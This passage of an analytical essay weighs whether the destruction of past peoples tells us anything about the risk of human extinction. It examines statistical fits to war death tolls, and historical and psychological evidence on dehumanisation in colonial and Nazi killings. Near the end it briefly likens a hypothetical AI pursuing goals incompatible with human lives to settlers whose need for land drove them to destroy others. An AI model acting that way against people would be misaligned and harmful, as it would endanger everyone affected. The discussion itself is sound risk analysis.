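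Extrapolating the death tolls of wars and genocides does not give an estimate of the chance of human extinction. If we extend the curve fitted to them, a conflict that has killed 3 per cent of humanity has about a 4 per cent chance of going on to kill 99 per cent, but no chance of killing everyone. The chance is zero because the method maps a death toll equal to the world population to infinity, so the zero is not evidence that some people would survive.

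Cirillo and Taleb tested whether gaps in the records could have skewed their results. In each of 100,000 trials, they removed up to 10 per cent of the larger conflicts at random, and the estimated shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the tail is thick within the range of past wars. But the deadliest conflict in their data, the Three Kingdoms wars in China, killed 19 per cent of humanity over several decades, so the test provides no evidence about death tolls between 19 and 100 per cent.

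Their list also misses conflicts in the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived. Like Steinhardt's, its threshold is too high to include the destruction of very small peoples such as the Moriori.

### Wars between states

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed a narrower but more reliable set of data in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and explained the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The data cover 95 wars between recognised states that began between 1823 and 2003, and count only battle deaths. They therefore leave out murdered civilians and conquests of peoples whom other governments didn't recognise as states, and they include none of the six peoples described earlier.

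Clauset found that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its exponent is 0.53 in the formula above, but he gives it as 1.53 because he writes the formula for the probability of each exact size. He estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million).

Clauset also tested whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945. There were ten large wars between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. When he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, most of them contained a quiet period at least as long. He estimates that the present one would have to last about another century before we could tell it apart from luck. The risk may still have changed, since 95 wars are too few to reveal anything but a dramatic change.

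Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* reports that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years in Clauset's model, with a 5 per cent chance of a wait under 400 years and a 5 per cent chance of one over 11,000. Clauset told the magazine that nobody should use such figures as predictions. Since no such war has occurred, he thinks the calculation suggests that the rules of conflict changed before the period he studied.

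The same formula implies that about a third of those billion-death wars would reach 8 billion deaths, and that a third of those would reach 64 billion, which is impossible. The formula must fail somewhere, but we can't determine from the 95 wars whether it fails before the death toll reaches the whole population.

Other curves fit the same wars about as well. In 2009, Clauset and two colleagues found that a log-normal distribution was also plausible. Its tail eventually thins faster than any power law's, so it would give a lower risk of extinction.

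### Estimates of extinction "on priors"

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have taken the step that these researchers avoided. Stephen Clare started from a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion battle deaths. If a new war breaks out every two years, there will be about 39 between 2023 and 2099:

39 × 0.0003 ≈ 1.2 per cent

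Clare lowered this slightly because war may have become less dangerous since 1945. His final estimate of extinction risk was 0.95 per cent, or about 1 in 8,000 per year.

Vasco Grilo thinks this is much too high. His essay *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) is subtitled "Yet again, not on priors". He uses "priors" to mean estimates we make from the historical record before considering particular dangers such as nuclear weapons.

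In an earlier analysis, Grilo looked at the share of the world's population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10 per cent of years. The power law gave almost the same risk as Clare's, but the generalised Pareto gave exactly zero.

The difference comes from the shape parameter. If the frequency of the largest recorded events falls faster with size than a power law predicts, the generalised Pareto can fit that faster decline. With a negative shape parameter, it has a maximum and gives anything larger a probability of zero. The next table uses invented numbers for events that kill at least 1 per cent of humanity, with *σ* fixed at one percentage point and only the shape varying.

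| Shape *ξ* | Chance of killing at least 2% | Chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.25 | 41% | About 2 in a million |
| 0 | 37% | 1 in 10^43 |
| −0.25 | 32% | Zero (the maximum is 5%) |

With only a few dozen large events, we could hardly tell these four curves apart at 2 per cent, yet they give chances of extinction ranging from 1 in 100 to zero.

For his 2024 essay, Grilo used a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. This time the generalised Pareto gave the higher risk, at 0.035 per cent per year, while the power law gave practically zero. Across all the types of distribution, the median was zero and the mean was 0.59 per cent per year. So the generalised Pareto doesn't always give the lower risk, and its estimate depends on the largest events in the data.

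Because these results varied so much, Grilo put more weight on a second method, which fitted power laws to smaller and smaller selections of the worst years.

| Years included | Estimated risk of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Worst 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Worst 22% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 33 years | About 1 in 6 billion |
| Worst 32 years | About 1 in 110 billion |

Grilo prefers the lower figures because extinction would lie at the extreme end of the tail, and the worst years are the closest to it. He considers 32 years a large enough sample. But adding one more year makes the estimated risk about 19 times higher, which suggests the estimate is unreliable. The years are also far from independent. The worst ones fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so a single war may account for many of the 32.

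Even the ranking of the years depends on a guess about how many deaths the catalogue misses. Peter Brecke, who compiled it, suggested that it includes only 3 to 5 per cent of conflict deaths in 1400, rising to all of them by 2000. He called this "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo used these percentages to scale up the older figures. Without that correction, the worst years would be those of the two world wars.

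### Why critics distrust very small probabilities

A risk of 1 in 110 billion per year means one extinction, on average, every 110 billion years, or about eight times the age of the universe. A record of 601 years can't directly support that estimate. Almost all the confidence in it comes from assuming that the chosen curve is right, so critics ask how sure we can be of that assumption.

Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of Grilo's lowest figure but give a 1 per cent chance to Clare's 1 in 8,000. Your overall estimate is then about 1 in 800,000 per year, because Clare's figure contributes almost everything:

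0.01 × 1/8,000 = 1/800,000

That is still a small risk, but it is well over 100,000 times Grilo's estimate. To get near his figure, you would have to be almost certain that Clare's model is wrong.

Grilo has replied that we shouldn't choose a model's weight without looking at its predictions, and that a high risk of extinction conflicts with the history of war. This is a good reason to dismiss the most pessimistic of his own fitted curves, which puts the risk at about 5 per cent per year. Under that curve, humanity would almost certainly have died out between 1400 and 2000. But under Clare's figure of 1 in 8,000 per year, humanity would have had about a 93 per cent chance of surviving those six centuries, so the record gives us almost no reason to reject it.

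Grilo also argues that the tail must depart from a power law, because a power law treats the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion like the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, and the second step is impossible. I think this proves less than he suggests. The limit on deaths rules out anything worse than extinction, but it doesn't make extinction improbable, since a weapon capable of killing 80 billion people would kill all 8 billion of us.

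Grilo compared an extinction-level war to a person growing as tall as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which past heights suggest will not happen. A critic answered that we rule this out because of what we know about muscles, food and lifespans, and that heights alone would justify much less confidence. A bell curve fitted to ordinary men makes a height of 2.42 metres extremely unlikely, yet more than 30 people have reached it. Some had medical conditions that made them grow, a cause absent in most people. An extinction-level war might also have a cause that was absent from earlier wars.

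Another reader proposed applying Grilo's method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. The method would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible, because the data would contain no large impacts. Grilo replied that the asteroid data would stop much further short of extinction. By his figures, the worst year of conflict killed about 1 per cent of humanity, while the worst year for asteroids killed less than a ten-millionth. Wars are therefore the better case for extrapolation, but any estimate for the last factor of 100, from 1 per cent of humanity to everyone, still has to rest on something other than the data.

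### From most people to everyone

Killing the last 1 per cent of humanity could be much harder than killing the first 1 per cent, even though each adds the same number to the death toll. If a war killed 99 per cent of humanity, 80 million people would still be alive, many of them because they were hard to reach. A curve fitted to death tolls contains no information about where people live or what survivors could eat.

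In past conquests, the conquering side survived. If one half of humanity exterminated the other, the death toll would be 50 per cent, and the winners would have no reason to continue killing. A war would cause human extinction only if it also killed the winners, intentionally or not.

Armies would also have trouble continuing a war after most people had died. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky suggest that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts because public pressure to stop grows and the fighting becomes too complicated to manage. These are plausible limits on wars that people have to keep fighting, but they would do little to stop an engineered disease that spread by itself, or a nuclear winter that ruined harvests after both sides had stopped fighting.

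All of this makes past wars a poor model for extinction, and mostly suggests that a simple extrapolation is too high. But it could also be too low. Many survivors of past conquests lived because someone outside the group spared or sheltered them. No outsiders could take in refugees from a disaster that affected the whole world.

For most of history, distance also kept the death toll down. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could spread to Gaul but could not affect people in Australia. They think today's weapons and connections between countries could allow a war to kill everyone. If so, most of the conflicts in their data had a limit that no longer applies.

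Grilo replies that weapons improved a great deal between 1400 and 2000, and that the data still suggest a tiny risk. But states had nuclear weapons for only the last 55 of those 601 years, and they never fought a war in which both sides used them. The data cover the change from muskets to machine guns, neither of which could have killed everyone.

### One hundred groups

The risk to all groups together can be very different from the risk to each. Imagine that humanity consists of 100 groups, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of dying out this century. If their fates are independent, so that the end of one makes no difference to the others, the chance that all of them die out is:

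0.1^100 = 10^−100

This probability is so small that even large errors in the 10 per cent estimate hardly matter. If each group's risk were 20 per cent, the chance that all of them died would still be about 1 in 10^70.

If we add a single cause that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would kill every group, the chance that everyone dies is at least 1 per cent, whatever the separate risks are. Halving the separate risk to every group leaves the total at 1 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared cause lowers it to 0.5 per cent.

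A historian in this imaginary world would struggle to tell whether a shared cause existed, because until it occurred, about ten of the 100 groups would die out in a typical century either way. So we can't estimate how likely the shared cause is even from a perfect count of destroyed peoples. We would have to study the cause itself, for example by finding out how a disease could spread to every continent or how long people could live on stored food after harvests failed.

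Real peoples were never independent in this way. European expansion brought ships, settlers and smallpox to hundreds of them, so their losses had a common origin. This expansion devastated whole continents, but it spared the Europeans, and most of the peoples it reached had some survivors.

A shared cause is also unlikely to end humanity unless each group is almost certain to die out. If each of the 100 groups independently had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 38,000. At 99 per cent for each group, the chance would be 37 per cent.

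## Were the destroyed groups regarded as non-human?

The objection raised at the start was that the conquerors regarded their victims as non-human. We need to know whether this is true before asking what it would imply about extinction.

*Dehumanisation* means regarding or describing people as less than human, and people may do one without the other. A government may treat a people as human in law while its newspapers call them vermin, and the killers may believe either or have no view. Official doctrine, public rhetoric and the killers' beliefs therefore need separate evidence. Evidence about beliefs is the hardest to find, because few killers wrote down what they thought, and those who later explained themselves in court had reasons to lie.

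### "True men"

In December 1511, the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos asked the Spanish colonists in his church on Hispaniola whether the Taíno they were working to death were not men with rational souls. He clearly thought the colonists were treating the Taíno as if they weren't human, but his rebuke would only work if the colonists knew they were. The Laws of Burgos, which the Spanish Crown issued a year later, allowed colonists to go on using forced labour but required them to teach the labourers Christianity, which implies that the Crown regarded the labourers as human.

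Priests in the colonies later complained to Rome that Spaniards were enslaving Indigenous people on the pretext that they were subhuman. Pope Paul III replied in June 1537 with the decree *Sublimis Deus*. He called the Indians "true men" who could receive the Christian faith, and forbade anyone to take their liberty or property, even if they never converted. He condemned those who wanted to treat them "as brute beasts", but the pretext he mentions in that passage is that they were not Catholics, rather than that they were subhuman.

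The decree had little force. In a companion document, Paul had threatened to excommunicate anyone who enslaved Indigenous people. According to Doctrine of Discovery, a website about the papal documents behind colonisation, opponents including some Franciscan missionaries appealed to King Charles, and Paul annulled the companion document in 1538. Another of the website's essays, *On the Papal Bull, Sublimis Deus*, argues that Paul never meant to end Spain's rule, so Indigenous people could at most hope to be free subjects of the Spanish Crown.

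According to the National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537*, Spain's leaders adopted the decree as policy, but conquistadors and colonists did not follow it. The Crown went further in the New Laws of 1542, which declared Indigenous people free and banned their enslavement. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws.

By then most of the Taíno were dead, and Mexico's population kept falling for another century. No decree could have stopped the epidemics, so that decline doesn't prove that recognising people as human was useless. But the Crown had at least some power to end forced labour, and people whom both the pope and the king had declared human were still forced to work.

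### What Sepúlveda conceded

In April 1550, Charles halted Spanish conquests in the Americas while a panel at Valladolid considered whether they were just. The panel had more than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. They heard from Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle, and Bartolomé de las Casas, the friar whose population figure for Hispaniola we cited earlier. Both men wanted to spread Christianity, but they disagreed about whether war and subjugation were a just way to do it.

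E-International Relations presents the debate as a dispute over who was "sufficiently 'human'" to have the natural protections that God gave to people. That description is reasonable as long as we notice the word "sufficiently", which makes humanity a matter of degree. Columbia College's *The New World* includes translated extracts from the treatise on which Sepúlveda based his case. In them, he calls the Indians "half-men" and says they differ from the Spanish almost as much as apes differ from men. But he also compares the difference to those between children and adults and between women and men, all of whom he considered human.

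Sepúlveda acknowledged that the people of Mexico had cities, trade and elected kings, but he argued that this showed only that they "are not bears or monkeys and are not totally lacking in reason". He considered them natural slaves, Aristotle's term for people whose judgement is so poor that others should rule them, and thought Spain could conquer them if they refused Spanish rule.

He also argued that missionaries could not preach safely until soldiers had subdued the country, so he assumed that the Indians had souls to save. The leading defender of the conquests ranked Indigenous people very low among human beings, but he justified war against them without excluding them from humanity.

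Las Casas replied with *In Defense of the Indians*. According to History on Trial's *New Spain*, he disputed the charge of barbarism, attacked Sepúlveda's sources and rejected conversion by force. The panel never reached a joint verdict. In 1573, the Crown told its officials to replace the word "conquest" with "pacification", and Spanish expansion continued.

The dates also suggest that the theory came after the practice. Defenders of forced labour were citing Aristotle by 1512, but Spaniards had been settling Hispaniola since 1493. Sepúlveda wrote his treatise in 1544, more than 20 years after Cortés took the Aztec capital.

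### Murder at Myall Creek

The law was clearer in nineteenth-century Australia. In June 1838, about a dozen stockmen, nearly all of them convicts or former convicts, rode to a cattle station at Myall Creek in New South Wales. They tied up a group of Wirrayaraay people camped beside the huts, led them away and killed at least 28 of them, mostly women, children and old men. Aboriginal people were subjects of the British Crown, so the killings were legally murder, and the colonial government put eleven of the men on trial. The first jury acquitted them in about 15 minutes. A second jury convicted seven, and the government hanged them that December.

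Much of the public rhetoric contradicted the law. The *Sydney Herald* campaigned against the prosecution and called Aboriginal people "black animals". According to a letter in a rival newspaper, a juror from the first trial had called them "a set of monkeys" who should be exterminated, but admitted that he knew the defendants were guilty of murder. We have only the letter writer's word for this. If it is accurate, the juror contradicted himself, because murder means killing a human being.

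One of the killers, Charles Kilmeister, worked at the station and had been friendly with the Wirrayaraay for weeks. It is hard to believe that he didn't know they were people. The hutkeeper, George Anderson, was also a convict and had lived beside the same families, but he refused to take part and later testified against the killers. The condemned men reportedly told their gaoler that they hadn't realised they were breaking the law, since colonists had killed Aboriginal people so often before. If they were telling the truth, they had learned from the colony that nobody would punish them, which is different from believing that their victims were animals.

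### Law, propaganda and killers in Nazi Germany

The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped Jews of their German citizenship and banned them from marrying or having sexual relations with people "of German or related blood". The Nazis who wrote these laws feared that Jews and other Germans would have children together, which makes sense only if both are human. Nazi racial doctrine ranked human groups and treated Jews as a uniquely dangerous one.

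Propagandists went further. *Der Untermensch* ("The Subhuman"), a 1942 SS pamphlet, described a creature with human-looking hands, eyes and mouth that was mentally and morally lower than any animal. But the psychologist Harriet Over, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), points out that Nazi writers often mixed animal insults with human ones. In one 1939 text, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and beggars, which are insults that apply only to people.

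In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for changes in this propaganda over time. They studied one form of dehumanisation, the denial that someone has a mind. They took 140 pieces published between 1927 and 1945 from an archive of English translations, and extracted 57,011 words about Jews. They counted how many of these words were on a list of 326 terms for mental states, which included terms for *agency*, such as "plan" and "think", and for *experience*, such as "hurt" and "enjoy".

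Landry and colleagues dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941 and fitted one trend line to the months before it and another to the months after. If propagandists helped prepare for mass murder by denying that Jews had minds, mental-state terms should have become rarer before that date. Experience terms did become rarer (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 3 per cent of the time). Agency terms showed no clear trend before the killing began, then became more common. Words such as "plans", "evil" and "hatred" appeared more often. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists had moved on to demonising Jews, portraying them as clever schemers with a subhuman moral character.

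For comparison, they also analysed passages from the same propaganda that were not about Jews. Experience terms became more common in those passages before 1941, so their decline in the passages about Jews doesn't seem to reflect a general change in style. The jump in agency terms was almost as large in the other passages (0.45 on the study's scale) as in those about Jews (0.47), so most of it could reflect a general change in wartime language, although the two sets of passages diverged afterwards.

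Even the first result rests on weak evidence. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and more than 80 per cent of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person selected all the passages, and the effects were small. Landry and colleagues call their findings suggestive and limit their conclusions to the people who produced the propaganda, who usually did not carry out the shootings.

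We have to rely on testimony to learn how the killers saw their victims. The historian Christopher Browning studied a reserve police battalion from Hamburg that shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Before the massacre, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted. Many of the others were sick or distressed during the shooting, and some slipped away. Browning attributes much of the men's participation to conformity, because those who refused left the shooting to their comrades and risked looking weak. The men's distress suggests that years of propaganda had not convinced them that they were killing vermin.

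The journalist Gitta Sereny asked Franz Stangl, who had commanded the Treblinka death camp, why the guards humiliated people they were going to kill anyway. He answered that it was to condition the men who had to do the killing, and make it possible for them. On his account, the guards needed dehumanisation because they would otherwise have recognised their victims as people. Stangl was in prison for his part in some 900,000 murders, so his explanation may also have been an excuse.

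### Human and subhuman at once

In these cases, perpetrators and their supporters call people animals but also treat them as human, by accusing them of crimes, preaching to them or passing laws to stop them marrying their neighbours. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks they are sincere in both. In *Less Than Human* (2011), he argued that we dehumanise people when we believe that they have a subhuman essence, a hidden nature that makes them what they are, whatever they look like. Over quotes his description of dehumanisation as "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence".

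Smith has since revised the theory. According to Over's *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020), Smith now thinks perpetrators see their victims as both human and subhuman, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem horrifying. This fits *Der Untermensch* very well, and perhaps the juror in Sydney. Over objects that cartoon animals are also both human and non-human, yet nobody finds them horrifying. She also asks what evidence could prove Smith wrong. Almost any text will fit the theory if it is supported both by perpetrators who talk about rats and by those who talk about traitors.

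The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom argue that much cruelty depends on recognising the victim as human. Manne discusses Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014 and said he was punishing women for preferring other men. He was furious because he knew that women could think, love and choose. Calling a person a rat also depends on this recognition because, as Manne points out, there is no sense in reminding a rat that it is a rat. When crowds in Vienna forced Jews to scrub the pavements in 1938, they enjoyed humiliating people who had been their neighbours, and that enjoyment depended on seeing them as human.

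This explains mockery and revenge well, but it is less good at explaining what happened in the gold mines of Hispaniola, where the Spaniards had no particular wish to make the Taíno suffer and didn't care enough to stop.

### Over's challenges and the replies

Over goes further than Manne and Bloom and doubts that "dehumanisation" describes what goes on in people's minds at all. She thinks propagandists compare people to lice as one of several ways to make them seem threatening, low in status and all alike. Hutu propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but people also use animals to represent their own side, as American revolutionaries did when they put a rattlesnake on their flag. She also warns against reading too much into experiments in which white Americans associate black Americans with apes. People can associate two things without confusing them, just as a laboratory rat can learn to associate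 a grey square with food without mistaking the square for food.

Over also disputes the link between dehumanisation and harm. People think of their pets as less than human and still look after them, while many victims are harmed because others attribute human qualities to them, such as disloyalty or cunning. So dehumanisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for violence. It could still be a cause, just as smoking causes many cases of lung cancer without being sufficient or necessary for the disease.

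In a reply, *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) accuse Over of attacking an "unrecognizable straw man". They say that no psychological account treats dehumanisation as an all-or-nothing denial that someone is human. This is a fair defence of their own work, in which people see others as somewhat less human, but it doesn't defend Smith, who does write about people thinking of others as subhuman creatures. In *Commentary on Over (2020)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) accept some of Over's points but call her challenges exaggerated. They suspect that propagandists use animal comparisons more often than her counterexamples suggest.

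Over answered that nobody knows, because nobody has systematically searched the historical record for both comparisons of victims to animals and descriptions of them in words that apply only to humans. She proposed that researchers count how often each appears in Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio broadcasts, and predicted that the two would turn up in the same texts.

Laboratory studies have since produced results on both sides. The main difficulty is that many of the traits researchers use to measure humanity, such as warmth and civility, are also desirable, so someone who denies that foreigners have them may only dislike foreigners. Vaes (2023), in *Dehumanization after all*, controlled for how desirable each trait was and still found a dehumanisation effect in two studies. But *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*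 (2024) reports the opposite pattern for punishment. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) defends the field but gives an example of how the trait lists can mislead. People would credit children with fewer of the "human" traits than adults, but that doesn't mean they dehumanise children.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They call violence *instrumental* if the perpetrator hurts someone to get something else, and *moral* if the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. Ignoring a victim's mind should make instrumental violence easier, because the perpetrator feels less sympathy. It shouldn't help with moral violence, because there is no point in punishing something that can't understand or suffer.

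Five experiments tested this with Americans recruited online. The experiments measured the victim's perceived humanity by asking participants how far the victim could plan, feel pain, love and hate. In the table, a negative correlation (*r*) means that participants who saw less humanity in the victims tended to be more willing to approve of the harm.

| Participants | What they considered | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
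|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | Sweatshops and animal experiments, or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers | *r* = −0.39 | *r* = −0.01 |
| 101 | Drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians, or ones that kill terrorists | *r* = −0.34 | *r* = 0.11 |
| 363 | Breaking a stranger's thumb for $2 million, or because he recruits women into prostitution | Willingness 4.64 out of 7 if "dehumanised", 3.90 if "humanised" | 4.04 and 4.13 |
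| 352 | Pricking a stranger's finger for $10, or because he is evil | Humanity 3.91 out of 5 after imagining the harm, 4.46 without | 3.98 and 3.78 |
| 362 | The same, but with the stranger asleep | 2.99 and 2.85 | 3.60 and 2.98 |

In the first four experiments, dehumanisation was associated with harm done for gain but not with harm done as punishment. In the last experiment, people who imagined punishing a sleeping stranger thought he had more of a mind than people who didn't, as if they needed him to be able to understand the punishment.

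The thumb experiment matters most for the claim that dehumanisation causes violence, because only there did Rai and colleagues vary the description of the victim and then measure willingness to hurt him. Its result is weak, since the difference between the two motives was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Participants in the "dehumanised" version read about "a man", while the others read about John, who was 29, ambitious and insecure. "A man" is a vague description but still identifies the victim as human, so the experiment may show only that people find it easier to hurt someone they know nothing about.

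Critics also said that Rai and colleagues defined dehumanisation too narrowly, as only the denial of minds. In *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018), Rai and colleagues call the narrow definition "a feature of our research, not a bug". It makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the belief that someone has a mind and is still a monster, which is what Smith thinks matters in genocide.

The participants only answered an online questionnaire and hurt no one, so the results may not apply to massacres. But the distinction between violence for gain and violence as punishment is useful for the historical cases. The colonists of Hispaniola wanted gold, and indifference to the Taíno made it easier to get. Nazi leaders accused Jews of plotting against Germany and claimed to be defending it. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have reduced the sympathy of ordinary Germans,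 who might otherwise have objected, more than it increased the hatred of Nazi officials. They didn't test this, but it would also explain how a Sydney newspaper could help killers on a remote cattle station, since its readers sat on the juries.

### Excuses after the fact

The sociologist Aliza Luft, who has studied the Rwandan genocide, suggests that dehumanisation is sometimes a result of killing. People who have killed their neighbours feel guilt and distress, and calling their victims cockroaches makes it easier to live with what they have done and to carry on.

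Some experiments seem to support this. Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla had participants read that humans had, or had not, been responsible for killing many aliens. Those who read that humans were responsible thought the aliens felt fewer of the emotions people consider uniquely human. The researchers found a broadly similar effect when British participants rated Indigenous Australians and white Americans rated Native Americans. Other researchers reported the effect among Chileans of European descent, who rated Indigenous Chileans after reading about the harm done by colonisation.

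The effect may not be reliable. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) note in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* that some of the earlier samples were small and that the key results were not always statistically significant. They ran three larger, preregistered studies. In the first, 252 British adults read about residents of Lagos. One group read that climate change was harming the residents and that people in Britain were partly responsible, another read that oil companies were responsible, and a third read nothing about harm. The group told that people in Britain were partly responsible felt more responsible, but didn't deny the residents uniquely human emotions. The other two studies, one of them about workers in the clothing industry, didn't find the effect either.

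Over is one of the researchers on that paper and so is not neutral, but they registered their plans in advance, which limits how far anyone's expectations could have shaped the results. The harm was also very indirect. Someone who feels a little guilty about carbon emissions has much less to excuse than someone who has killed a family, so Luft could still be right about Rwanda.

### Land

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe explained settler violence by the settlers' need for land, not by what they thought of their victims. He argued that settlers come to stay and the people already living on the land are in their way, so settler colonialism "destroys to replace". He called invasion "a structure not an event", meaning that the pressure to remove the original inhabitants continues long after the first fighting ends. Removal can take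 the form of killing, expulsion or assimilation, because any of these reduces the number of people with a claim to the land.

His best evidence is a comparison within the United States. White Americans wanted labour from black people and land from Native Americans, and defined the two groups in opposite ways. One black ancestor was enough to make someone black, which increased the number of people whom owners could enslave. But people could stop counting as Native American if they had too many white ancestors, so the group shrank. These rules make sense if slaveholders gained from having more slaves and settlers gained from having fewer Native Americans. There would be no obvious reason for the rules to differ if white Americans had simply been sorting people by how human they seemed.

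Wolfe also discussed the Cherokee, whom the United States expelled from the south-east in the 1830s. Many Cherokee were successful farmers, some owned slaves, and they had adopted a written constitution much like the American one. According to Wolfe, this made the state of Georgia more determined to remove them, because their farms and constitution showed that they planned to stay. If settlers had attacked Native Americans for seeming savage, becoming more like the settlers should have protected the Cherokee.

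The theory fits Tasmania, where colonists wanted pasture, and Myall Creek, where they were spreading cattle across Wirrayaraay country. It fits Hispaniola less well, because the Spaniards wanted the Taíno for their labour, and it doesn't explain why the Nazis murdered Jews who owned no land. The theory is also hard to test, because Wolfe defines elimination so broadly that both massacring people and granting them citizenship can count.

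The demand for land also can't explain why settlers thought they were entitled to take it. Many poor English farmers wanted more land in the 1820s, but they didn't form armed parties to kill or drive out the people of the next county. Laws and neighbours stopped them, and they probably also thought of those people as their own kind. Contempt for the inhabitants helps to explain why settlers were prepared to kill them for their land.

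### Cause, excuse or neither

In the Spanish colonies, dehumanisation looks more like an excuse than a cause. The Crown and the Church both held that Indigenous people were human, and the best-known argument for their inferiority came decades after the conquests began. Some colonists may really have thought of the Taíno as beasts, as the priests reported. But the colonists had strong reasons to exploit them anyway, and the rebels in Peru fought the New Laws because those laws threatened their income.

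In New South Wales, regarding Aboriginal people as non-human probably contributed to the killings, mainly through its effect on bystanders. The stockmen came to Wirrayaraay country because of the demand for land, and they had learned that the colony rarely punished such killings. Calling Aboriginal people monkeys and "black animals" made it easier for juries and newspapers to protect the killers.

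The case that dehumanisation helped cause mass killing is strongest for Nazi Germany, where years of antisemitic propaganda came first. But that propaganda portrayed Jews as a powerful enemy at least as often as vermin, and fear of an enemy may have done more to motivate the leaders. Dehumanisation probably mattered more in keeping the public indifferent and, if Stangl was telling the truth, in helping guards do their work, although the policemen at Józefów apparently killed without it.

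Lothar von Trotha also presented his victims as a guilty enemy. In his order against the Herero, he accused them of murder, theft and mutilating wounded soldiers, which are crimes only people can commit.

On Rēkohu, there is little sign that dehumanisation was a cause or an excuse. In 1870, Rakatau Katihe, one of the Māori claimants, told the Native Land Court how his people had taken the islands. He said they had caught all the Moriori and killed some of them, and that "it was in accordance with our custom". He was defending a claim to land, which he thought conquest was enough to establish, and he didn't suggest that the Moriori were anything other than people.

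## If the victims were regarded as non-human, does the inference to human extinction fail?

We can write the objection as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Conquerors destroyed other peoples because they regarded them as non-human.
2. Nobody regards the whole of humanity as non-human.
3. So the destruction of those peoples is no evidence about the destruction of everyone.

Premise 1 is only partly true. Dehumanisation seems to have helped the killers in Nazi Germany and New South Wales, but there is little sign of it on Rēkohu, and Wolfe thought that the settlers' demand for land mattered more. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also need the assumption that people are in danger only from someone who regards them as non-human. If every house fire in a village's history had begun with a candle, a villager who owned no candles would be safe from that kind of fire, but faulty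 wiring could still burn the house down.

The 2026 LessWrong essay on defeatism has a different version of the objection, in which the colonisers' contempt was a "prior commitment" that their victims could not have changed, whereas people can steer AI. This version relies on who is in control rather than, like the original, on how people see one another.

### Was contempt a prior commitment?

Australia is a useful test because the British recorded their intentions there. *An antipodean genocide?* (Moses, 2000) traces how those intentions changed. When the government sent out the first fleet in 1787, it told the governor, Arthur Phillip, how to treat Aboriginal people. He was to "conciliate their affections" and punish anyone who wantonly killed them. The British ranked Aboriginal people lowest in human development, but they believed that all humans shared a common nature and that anyone could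 advance. In 1814 a later governor, Lachlan Macquarie, opened a school for Aboriginal children. The next year he gave local families land, huts and boats, hoping that they would take up farming. The families sold what he gave them and went back to the bush.

These intentions were benign only by the standards of empires. The British declared the whole continent Crown land without a treaty or compensation. When someone speared Phillip's huntsman, Phillip sent a party to kill any six Aboriginal men, but it failed to find any.

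Attitudes hardened as the settlers took more land. In 1822 Britain cut the duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool. Sheep farmers spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds, and Aboriginal people fought back. According to Moses, governments became willing to consider extermination when this resistance threatened the colony's main industry. On his account, the intent to destroy developed out of a conflict over land, decades after the British arrived.

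If Moses is right, there was no prior commitment to elimination in Australia, though there may have been one elsewhere. Diplomacy might still have failed, because Moses thinks the destruction of Aboriginal society was inevitable once the British had decided to turn the land over to grazing. So the LessWrong essay may be right that the victims could not have changed the outcome, but wrong about the reason. Moses's account is also less reassuring about AI than the essay's, because it implies that finding no contempt for us in an AI would not show that we were safe. The British in Australia became more dangerous when their plans for the land turned out to be incompatible with the lives of the people on it.

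### Deaths that nobody intended

Most Aboriginal deaths during colonisation did not result from a policy of extermination. Moses attributes most of the fall in population to disease, malnutrition, alcohol, a lower birth rate and more fighting between Aboriginal groups. In central Mexico, too, epidemics were the main cause. The objection doesn't apply to deaths like these, because smallpox infects people whether or not others regard them as human.

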